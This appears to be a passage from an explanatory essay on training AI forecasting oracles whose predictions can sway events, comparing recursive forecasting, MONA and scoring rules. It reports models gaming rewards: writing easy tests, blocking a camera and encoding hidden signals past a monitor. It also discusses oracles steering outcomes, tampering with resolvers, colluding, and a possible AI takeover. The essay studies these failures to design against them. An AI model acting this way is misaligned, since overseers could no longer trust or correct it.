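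A short list of allowed answers also limits only what each answer can convey, and answers that are harmless individually can still combine into a dangerous message. Choosing one of eleven values conveys about 3.5 bits, so 5,000 open questions convey roughly 17,000 bits, or about a page of text. An oracle with longer-term goals might use that capacity to send such a message.

Operators could combine the two designs by hiding a random share of the answers, training only on the hidden ones, and restricting every answer to the eleven values. Hiding the scored answers removes the reward for starting a run. The restriction limits the harm a model with some other goal could do through the answers people read.

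## Rewarding a chain of short forecasts in place of the distant outcome

Hiding answers stops them from influencing the bank, but the trainers still wait five years for each score. Recursive forecasting, proposed in Arun's post for Redwood Research, shortens the wait instead. The oracle predicts the answer it will give a little later, and the trainers score that prediction as soon as the later answer arrives. They compare only the last answer with the actual outcome.

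Arun wrote most of the post but credits most of its ideas to a collaborator named Alex. Recursive forecasting is meant for models like Requiem, which forecast well a few weeks ahead but only sounded good at three months. In the story, it is August 2032 and Requiem's users want to know who will win the presidential election on 7 November. With this method, they would ask Requiem in August what it will say in September about its October forecast. In September they would ask what it will say in October, and in October they would ask who will win. Each answer is scored against the next one, and the October answer is scored against the election result.

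The method assumes that the model is what Arun calls a "myopic fitness-seeker", which mainly wants reward, or something like it, and cares only about reward that arrives soon. Such a model may be able to forecast the election accurately but have no reason to do so unless accuracy will soon be rewarded. The method wouldn't help if Requiem cared about something else, such as pleasing the person who asked.

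### The bank question in sixty steps

Suppose the operators ask about the bank every month, starting at the end of December 2026. The oracle gives sixty answers, p₁ to p₆₀, before the question resolves at the end of December 2031. The loss for each answer except the last is its squared difference from the next one, (pₜ − pₜ₊₁)². The last answer is compared with the outcome y, so its loss is (p₆₀ − y)². If the bank fails in 2028, the chain ends then and the trainers compare the latest answer with 1.

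An answer has the lowest expected squared loss when it equals the average of the values that might follow it. The best last answer is therefore the bank's true chance of failing in the final month. The best answer a month earlier is the average of the possible last answers, and if those are honest, this is again the true chance of failing. The same reasoning, repeated 58 more times, reaches the first answer. In symbols, with Eₜ for the average over everything that might happen after answer t,

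pₜ = Eₜ[pₜ₊₁] = Eₜ[pₜ₊₂] = … = Eₜ[y].

All of this depends on the trainers checking the final answer against what happens to the bank. If they never did, the oracle could answer 50% every month without penalty.

It also follows that accurate forecasts shouldn't drift predictably. An oracle that forecasts 10% today but predicts that its forecast will be 12% next month should forecast 12% now. *Martingale Score* (2025) calls this lack of predictable drift the martingale property and treats it as the mark of a rational forecaster. The forecasts can still change. If next month's forecast has an 80% chance of being 8% and a 20% chance of being 18%, today's forecast should be 10%.

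For banks that survive, the forecasts should fall over time, because each month that passes leaves less time to fail. A bank that starts with a 10% chance of failing, and faces the same risk every month, should have a forecast of 9.84% if it survives the first month. It also has a 0.18% chance of failing in that month, which would raise the forecast to 100%, so the expected forecast stays at 10%. If trainers left failed banks out of the monthly scores, the oracle would learn to answer 0%.

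The monthly scores are much less noisy than the outcome. An honest 10% forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.09. In an accurate chain, the expected losses of the sixty monthly forecasts add up to the same 0.09, averaging 0.0015 each. If news about the bank arrives evenly and next month's answers are accurate, the rough test used earlier needs only about ten questions, instead of 580, to tell a 5% forecast from the correct 10%.

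### Learning from the next forecast

Arun compares the method to temporal-difference learning, which Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrated with a weatherman who forecasts Saturday's rain every day of the week. Suppose he says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The usual method waits for Saturday and then corrects both forecasts. A temporal-difference method raises its forecasts for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's figure is in. For the bank, the update is

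pₜ ← pₜ + α(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ),

where α sets the size of the correction.

A learner can learn more from a forecast than from the actual outcome. In Sutton's example, a board-game player meets a new position that leads to a familiar one. The familiar position has lost 90% of the time, but this time the player goes on to win. A learner that looks only at the result concludes that the new position is good, while a temporal-difference learner concludes that it is bad. The second conclusion is more likely to be right because the familiar position's record summarises many games.

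But this works only if the later forecast is already good. Suppose an oracle starts out wrong about questions of every length and learns about each length separately. After a month of results, it can get one-month questions right. Those answers then give it good targets for two-month questions, and so on. It gets five-year questions right only after sixty rounds, which take five years with live monthly questions. Trainers could go faster by running the rounds on past events, or by using a model that applies what it learns at one length to the next. Arun hopes to avoid most of the delay, because the proposal is mainly meant to motivate a model that can already forecast, and it might work before any training.

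Shorter steps don't always shorten the incentivized episode. In Sutton's wider family of methods, a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much each change in the forecast also corrects earlier forecasts. With λ = 0, it corrects only the latest one. Sutton proves that with λ = 1, a simple linear forecaster ends up with exactly the same weight changes as if it had waited for the outcome, so the episode still lasts five years even though the calculations are done every month. Scoring every dated forecast against the final outcome, as Ye and colleagues do, also leaves the episode at its full length.

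### Half a percentage point a month

In Arun's account, an oracle's ignorance about banks affects the chain only once, because later copies of the model lack the same knowledge and can't correct it. A bias that every copy shares, and expects the others to share, is worse because it enters at every step.

Suppose each copy slightly favors alarming answers, and answers half a percentage point above its forecast of the next copy's answer. The last answer is then half a point too high, and the one before it is a full point too high. The first is 30 points too high, so a bank with a 10% chance of failing gets a forecast of 40%.

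The chain penalises this error very lightly. Each half-point adds 0.000025 to the expected loss, so all sixty add 0.0015. The same 30-point error in a single forecast scored on the outcome would add 0.09, sixty times as much. Longer steps reduce the problem, but they also give each answer more time to influence events before it is scored.

| Time between answers | Answers in the chain | First answer for a 10% bank | Added loss along the chain | Added loss for the same error in one direct forecast |
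|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 12.5% | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| Three months | 20 | 20% | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |
| One month | 60 | 40% | 0.0015 | 0.0900 |

These figures are for the Brier loss, under which a steady preference for higher answers adds the same amount at each step. Arun notes that the bias compounds exponentially under the log score. A preference just strong enough to add half a percentage point to a 10% forecast would then raise the first answer in a chain of sixty to roughly 75%.

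Arun expects training to correct such a bias quickly, because it produces a visible error at every step where it appears. The arithmetic partly supports this. By the rough test used earlier, trainers would need about 240 pairs of consecutive answers to detect a drift of half a point, and 240 banks would supply them in a month. *Martingale Score* measures whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its revisions, which reveals a model that grows more confident in what it already believed. But a half-point drift that was the same for every starting belief would leave that measure at zero, so trainers should also check the average revision.

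### What has to hold until 2031

Arun sets several conditions that are hard to meet over a five-year chain, including that the developers keep control of the rewards until the last step. As described earlier, a hostile AI might control the scoring by 2031, and the effect would spread back along the chain because each copy predicts the next one's answer. Arun therefore suggests using the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any such takeover, or for early signs of one.

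The final measurement also has to track what the developers care about. In Arun's example, developers ask the oracle which technique will be best at exposing misaligned AIs, but they can test the techniques only on models they have deliberately made misaligned. The oracle is then rewarded for naming a technique that does well on those models, even if it would miss AIs that became misaligned unintentionally. The risk grows if developers train another AI to get good forecasts from the oracle, because that AI could learn to tamper with the measurements.

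The oracle must also believe that the developers will carry out the plan. Having sixty steps makes this harder, because each copy must expect the later copies to believe it too. If the developers had a 2% chance of abandoning the plan each month, only about 30% of chains would reach the end. A copy that expected the plan to collapse in 2029 would try to predict what a copy in 2029 would say with nothing at stake.

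Finally, the forecast should do little to make itself come true. Arun imagines several AI companies asking an oracle whether their rivals will stay cautious for the next six months. The oracle predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides it is too risky to hold back alone, so they speed up and the prediction comes true.

### Influence from one month to the next

In the monthly chain, each reward depends on one month of events instead of five years. But depositors can react to an answer within that month, and the next copy will take their reaction into account.

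An oracle scored on next month's answer usually has less incentive to influence it than an oracle scored on the outcome has to influence the outcome. Either oracle gains by making what it is scored on more predictable, but one month normally settles little of the uncertainty about a bank, so next month's answer leaves little uncertainty to remove. For the earlier bank with s = 0.1, the accurate answer was 10% and the best-scoring answer was 5%. If an announcement has the same proportional effect on next month's forecast, and the month settles a sixtieth of the uncertainty, the best-scoring answer is 9.9%. In the final month the oracle is scored on the outcome itself, so it has the full incentive again, though its answer then has only a month to take effect. These small distortions can also accumulate along the chain, as any other shared bias does.

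A chain of accurate forecasts can still be self-confirming. If the AI first gives the fragile bank a 67% chance of failing and depositors respond to that forecast, its later forecasts will also average 67%, and two in three such banks will fail. In the bank-run example with three accurate forecasts, a chain could start at 10%, 60% or 90% and stay consistent to the end. Splitting the reward into monthly steps doesn't favour the harmless chain, which starts at 10%.

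Hudson and Treutlein mentioned in 2023 that someone might chain forecasts over single short periods to predict further ahead, but they doubted that short periods would make predictions safe. They objected to rewarding an oracle for the state of its open forecasts because a new answer can change those forecasts immediately. The same objection applies to every link in the chain except the last.

Copies could also help one another's scores without affecting the bank. Suppose the second-to-last answer was 10%, and then bad news raises the true chance of failure to 50%. A copy that cares only about its own score says 50%, but one that also cares about the previous copy's score says 30%, which cuts the expected loss of the two answers together from 0.41 to 0.33. Depositors would see a forecast that responds too slowly to bad news. Arun is unsure how serious collusion would be, and thinks it would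 be hard to shape the world just by answering the same question repeatedly, but the copies in a chain could collude this way even if they can't shape the world at all.

### An overseer's judgement in place of later reward

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reward each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, and pass no reward from a later step back to an earlier one. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

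The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first two, which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether the second step's reward also trained the first step.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write a program that passes them | Correct but very easy tests, and poor programs that passed them | Lower scores on the model's own tests, higher scores on hidden ones |
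| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries whose tone secretly signalled nationality | Decisions about as good as possible without knowing nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera, in a small grid world | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

In the loan task, nationality by design predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to use nationality even though a monitor penalised any mention of it.

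MONA's results depend on how good the overseer's foresight is. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's judgements in the grid world, agents had to look several steps ahead to do the task reliably, and those that looked too far ahead blocked the camera. With no foresight from the overseer, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Very noisy foresight led to more cheating than no foresight.

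Basing approval on real consequences also brought the cheating back. In one version of the loan task, the overseer based its approval of a summary on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The model in training soon learned to vary the tone of its summaries by nationality to steer the frozen model's decisions. Recursive forecasting has a similar structure, since the score for one answer depends on a later copy's answer, given after seeing what has happened. This experiment is the best evidence so far that a model could learn to steer its successor, although it involved loan summaries, not forecasts.

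For the bank question, a MONA overseer would have to judge in 2026 whether 10% is a good answer. The oracle would gain nothing by starting a bank run, because its reward wouldn't depend on whether the bank fails. But it would learn to report the overseer's opinion. If the true chance of failure is 10% and the overseer believes it is 20%, the oracle does best by saying 20%. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can outperform the expert whose judgement it uses, because it can search for the action the expert would value most. When the answer is only a probability, however, the answer the expert would value most is the expert's own estimate.

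The overseer might learn from the oracle's reasoning and revise its opinion. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they make it easier to win approval with a single misleading answer. That is Requiem's original fault, and MONA doesn't address it.

They also accept that MONA will miss some excellent strategies, such as the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, and point out that it removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour. An agent might still find a harmful plan by chance, or pursue a goal it picked up elsewhere.

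Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer instead of a perfect judge. In the original team's published data, agents given ordinary training cheated by blocking the camera 91.5% of the time. Agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never did, and they completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat. Heath also ran most settings only once.

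### Feedback on forecasts before they resolve

Arun reports no experiment with recursive forecasting, but a system called Milkyway does something fairly similar. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Milkyway returns to the same open question several times and compares its notes. If a later visit shows that it overlooked a factor or was certain too soon, it adds short advice to a file that it reads next time. The file can't contain predicted answers, and the model's weights don't change. After the question resolves, the outcome is used to check the advice. Milkyway therefore learns from changes in its forecasts without being rewarded for making them agree.

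Trainers could also replace the oracle's next forecast with next month's market price. Copies would then find it harder to collude, since traders set the price. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* reports that training on Polymarket prices was more stable than training on outcomes, but describes a later switch to outcomes because prices brought "limits and biases". Xu et al. list thin trading and herding among the causes of errors in market prices. If traders read the oracle's answers, the oracle could also gain by moving the price.

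In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), Chai, Liao and colleagues ran the closest test of MONA's idea on real forecasts. They trained a fairly small model without using outcomes. Another model, GLM-5.2, graded each stage of the trained model's research on the choice of searches, handling of evidence, reasoning, basis for the probability and accuracy of its notes. Invented facts and other serious faults earned the lowest possible reward.

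On 229 ForecastBench questions, this training lowered the model's average Brier loss from 0.192 to 0.151, better than the 0.184 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. A second training method reached only 0.176. On 126 Polymarket questions, the model trained with the first method scored 0.147, better than the 0.174 of its grader, GLM-5.2, though it also had a better system for managing its notes. On a third benchmark, FutureX, the first method did not improve the model's performance.

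These results show that immediate judgement can do more than reward polished writing, but it is less clear why it worked. Chai and colleagues checked 150 forecasts by leading models on 30 questions and found that those with faulty reasoning were right about as often as the rest. They conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning, but the finding could also mean that the faults they looked for have little effect on accuracy. Their tests needed outcomes by September 2026, so they can't show whether the same grades would pick out good reasoning about a bank's chances in 2031.

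## Scoring rules that remove the gain from influence

The proposals so far change which answers the trainers score, or when they score them. The trainers could instead change the scoring formula and keep the original procedure, in which the operators publish a forecast in 2026 and the trainers score it in 2032.

### Why other proper scoring rules fail too

The bank calculation used the Brier loss, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that every other strictly proper scoring rule can fail in the same way. For a yes/no question, a smooth proper rule gives the forecast p an expected score of

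G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

when the event's true chance is q. Here G is a curve that bends upwards and G′ is its slope. An accurate forecast of p earns G(p). Because the curve bends, some accurate forecasts earn more than others, and an oracle that can influence the bank gains by moving towards them. For the Brier loss with its sign reversed, G(p) is −p(1 − p), which is highest at 0% and 100%.

Once depositors read the forecast, q depends on p. As the announced probability rises, the expected score changes at the rate

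G″(p)(q(p) − p) + s·G′(p),

where s is the forecast's influence, as before, and G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. At the accurate answer the first part is zero. The second part is zero only if the forecast has no influence or happens to fall where the curve is flat. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the world's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring answer is almost never accurate, leaving aside answers of exactly 0% or 100%.

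Setting the rate to zero gives the size of the error:

|p − q(p)| = |s| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

For the Brier loss, this is s times the answer's distance from 50%, so it is at most s/2. Dividing it by 1 − s gives the distance from the accurate answer.

In simulations of yes/no questions, the largest errors matched these limits for s up to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also tried questions with five outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated responses, of which 948 gave a result in time. The average distance between the announced and actual probabilities was 0.10, roughly the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Forecasts had a lot of influence in these random worlds, so errors on most real questions may be smaller.

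### A rule that keeps yes/no answers nearly accurate

Under the error formula, the error is small when the curve bends sharply compared with its slope. The exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp)/K does this everywhere. Its error is s/K, which trainers can make as small as they like by raising K. With K = 85, the oracle's best answer for the fragile bank is a 73.3% chance of failure, and the actual chance is then 72.3%, whereas under the Brier loss the oracle announced certain failure.

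The drawback is that some errors matter far more than others. With K = 85, the penalty for a small error more than doubles with each percentage point, so an error near 67% is penalized about 1.4 million times as much as the same error near 50%. An oracle trained this way would learn almost nothing about low-risk banks. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps errors this small has this problem, and that the problem grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

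The oracle would still prefer some accurate answers to others. In the bank-run example with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, it would prefer the one at 90% under this rule, and the one at 10% under the mirror-image rule, which uses e^(−Kp). Chan (2022) constructed another simple class of rules that avoids rewarding manipulation, but only for yes/no questions and, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, for particular kinds of response.

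With three outcomes, such as independence, merger and failure, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the score would have to bend sharply in every direction at once. The curves joining accurate forecasts with equal scores would then have to close into tiny loops, which can't nest inside one another to fill a triangle. As influence weakens, the smallest achievable error shrinks only in proportion.

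### Making harm unprofitable

An oracle can also influence the bank through its later answers. Human forecasters can also influence outcomes after making their forecasts, by other means. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a market on terrorist attacks may reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may reward sabotage. They characterise the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for harming the person who pays for the forecasts.

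For the bank, such a rule must never pay more for failure than for survival, whatever the oracle answered. The Brier loss violates this for every answer above 50%. Trainers can fix it by adding one point if the bank survives:

score = (1 − y) − (p − y)².

The bonus doesn't depend on the answer, so an oracle with no influence still does best by being honest. But when depositors read the forecast, the highest-scoring answer for the fragile bank is 0%, which earns 0.80 on average, compared with 0.11 for the accurate 67%. The oracle now gains by giving false reassurance instead of by causing a run.

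The mirrored exponential rule avoids both faults. It always gives a higher score when a bank survives, and the oracle's best answer for the fragile bank is 60%, close to the actual chance of 61%. But an error at 60% lowers the score by less than a billionth of a billionth as much as an error at 10%, so the oracle would have practically no reason to get fragile banks right.

Shi and colleagues also found that, in the worst case, a safe mechanism for n forecasters must pay out roughly n times as much as an unsafe one. That expense could deter a company from using a safe mechanism with its employees, but it doesn't arise in AI training, where the rewards aren't money.

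The designer must also know what counts as harm, which is the harder requirement. If the question is only whether the bank will fail, the designer just needs to know that failure is worse than survival. If the bank may also merge, the designer needs to know how bad a merger is compared with failure, because an action that prevents one may cause the other. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to designers who are unsure of these values and find a similar overpayment.

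Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends a decision and predicts its results. They prove that rewarding the expert for revealing anything about those results beyond their expected value can lead the expert to recommend a worse decision, because such a reward favours decisions with predictable results. Under the Brier score, for instance, the expert would prefer a decision that was certain to end badly to a better one with ten equally likely outcomes.

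Their solution amounts to selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose the trainers offer shares that pay one point if the bank survives, at every price from 0 to 1. An oracle that gives the bank a 90% chance of surviving buys every share priced below 0.9, which reveals its forecast. Its profit is exactly half the score with the survival bonus. The designer doesn't have to list the value of every outcome in advance, but somebody must measure the value of the one that happened. The oracle could gain by influencing that measurement.

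### Two forecasters of the bank's fate

Another approach subtracts a rival's score. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes a 2004 version that compares each expert with the average of the others.

Suppose one oracle, the announcer, publishes p. A second oracle, the rival, reads the announcement and gives its own forecast, r, which nobody else sees until the question resolves. Each oracle's score is the other's Brier loss minus its own, so the two scores always add up to zero. If q is the chance of failure after the announcement, the announcer's expected score is

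(r − q)² − (p − q)².

The uncertainty term, q(1 − q), cancels, as it did when trainers compared answers within a group. Making the bank's fate easier to predict helps both oracles equally, so neither gains an advantage. The rival can't influence depositors, so it does best by answering r = q. This leaves the announcer with a score of −(p − q)², which is highest when its announcement is accurate.

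| Announcement about the fragile bank | Chance of failure | Announcer's expected loss | Rival's expected loss | Announcer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1000 | 0.0900 | −0.0100 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.1580 | 0.1508 | −0.0072 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.2222 | 0.2222 | 0 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.0500 | 0.0475 | −0.0025 |

An oracle scored alone gets its best score by announcing that failure is certain. When it is scored against the rival, the same announcement puts it slightly behind. By the rough test used earlier, a learner would need about 300 such questions to detect the difference.

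Here the rival answers after the announcement and allows for its effect. This timing is crucial because an oracle competing against forecasts people have already made can gain by making them wrong, as shown earlier.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

An accurate announcement may still do harm, and sometimes no accurate announcement exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, because it doesn't trigger extra care and the risk stays at 90%. A hidden rival wouldn't help, since 70% also has the smallest error of any possible announcement.

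Hudson therefore asks two or more oracles what would happen under each possible decision, and lets people choose. Suppose a regulator is comparing two rescue plans for the bank. The bank has a 50% chance of failing under plan A and a 75% chance under plan B. (The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm that Hudson repeats.) If a single oracle answers honestly, the regulator chooses A and the oracle's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the oracle claims that A has an 80% chance of failing, the regulator chooses B, and the oracle's honest forecast for B has an expected loss of only 0.19. The regulator doesn't discover the lie because it never tries plan A.

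Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the regulator always picks the plan that looks best. Two forecasters with zero-sum scores can prevent it if the regulator uses the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster lies about A, the regulator still uses the other's 50% and chooses A, and the liar falls behind by 0.09. If both lie about A, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth. If both claim that B has only a 30% chance of failing, the regulator chooses B. Either can then gain 0.20 by correcting its own forecast, because the regulator will still choose B based on the other's false one.

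Hudson proves that whenever no oracle can do better by changing its own answers, the regulator chooses the best plan and receives honest forecasts for it. The proof assumes that every oracle knows the true probabilities and that the regulator always uses the most favourable forecast. With exactly two oracles, the result also holds if the regulator averages their forecasts, under a standard condition on its preferences. The regulator must be able to judge which predicted result is better, but the score doesn't need to include the values of outcomes.

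Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scores of this kind can work, so trainers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident. The oracles have no positive incentive to be accurate about rejected plans, but the regulator can give them one by choosing at random among the plans it would accept.

The options also have to be specific. If "rescue the bank" leaves the terms open, a forecast can still influence them. The regulator could compare a thousand detailed plans by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about ten comparisons.

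Operators could use the same method to decide what to publish. In the fragile bank example, honest forecasts of each option's consequences would give them a good reason to publish nothing.

### Experiments, copies and collusion

Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the model learn from its effect on a simulated decision maker. Without joint scoring, the model became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, because it steered the choice towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kept improving.

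In one version, the rival was a copy of the model that gave identical forecasts. The two scores were always equal, but the model still learned because each update treated the copy's forecast as fixed. In a second version, random changes inside the network made the two forecasts differ slightly. When Hudson applied the second version to models that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker, it reduced the manipulation more than training in which forecasts had no influence on decisions. Its advantage over identical copies was not statistically significant. Outcomes in the simulation arrived immediately and the decision maker followed a fixed formula, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work with depositors or five-year waits.

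Two oracles that maximize only their own scores can't both gain by colluding, because their scores add up to zero however many questions they answer. With more than two, cooperation can help keep forecasts honest. A preprint of the same paper, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), proves that averaging the forecasts works for any number of oracles if groups of them can coordinate, because the others can then cooperate to profit from one that misreports.

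But collusion doesn't lower the pair's scores either. If both oracles had another goal that a bank run would serve, the announcer could say 100%, the rival could agree, and both would score zero, just as they would by being honest. Two copies of one model might do this without communicating if each expected the other to answer as it did. Training would push the rival back towards the correct 95% only if it sometimes gave an answer other than 100%.

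Unequal knowledge is probably a more common problem. If the rival always answered 50%, its loss would always be 0.25, and the announcer would again do best by announcing certain failure. The announcer can also gain if the rival underestimates only bank runs. Suppose the rival expects a 60% chance of failure after an announcement that makes the actual chance 95%. The announcer then gains 0.12 on average by starting the run. Hudson acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet cover forecasters with different information. Using copies of one model reduces these differences but also makes collusion easier.

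### Over five years

None of these rules shortens the incentivized episode, because the trainers still need the result from 2031. The rules differ in what an oracle can gain by influencing the bank or the resolver in the meantime. The table assumes the oracle has already forecast a 10% chance of failure.

| Scoring rule | Extra score if the record shows survival instead of failure | Can influencing the bank pay? | Can influencing the resolver pay? |
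|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Rising exponential rule | Negative | Yes, towards failure | Yes, to record a failure |
| Brier loss with survival bonus | 1.80 | Yes, towards survival | Yes, to hide a failure |
| Joint score, rival also at 10% | 0 | No | No |
| Joint score, rival at 12% | 0.04 | Slightly | Slightly |

The survival bonus more than doubles the reward for keeping a real failure off the record, so it would be a poor choice if the oracle had any access to the resolver.

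Joint scoring does best on both counts as long as the oracles agree. Even if their forecasts differ by two percentage points, the stake is only a twentieth of what it is under the Brier loss. But the oracle with the higher forecast then gains if the bank fails, which is the kind of incentive Shi and colleagues set out to eliminate. If that oracle is the announcer, it could act on the incentive through its later published answers, and the rival's hidden forecasts couldn't counteract them.
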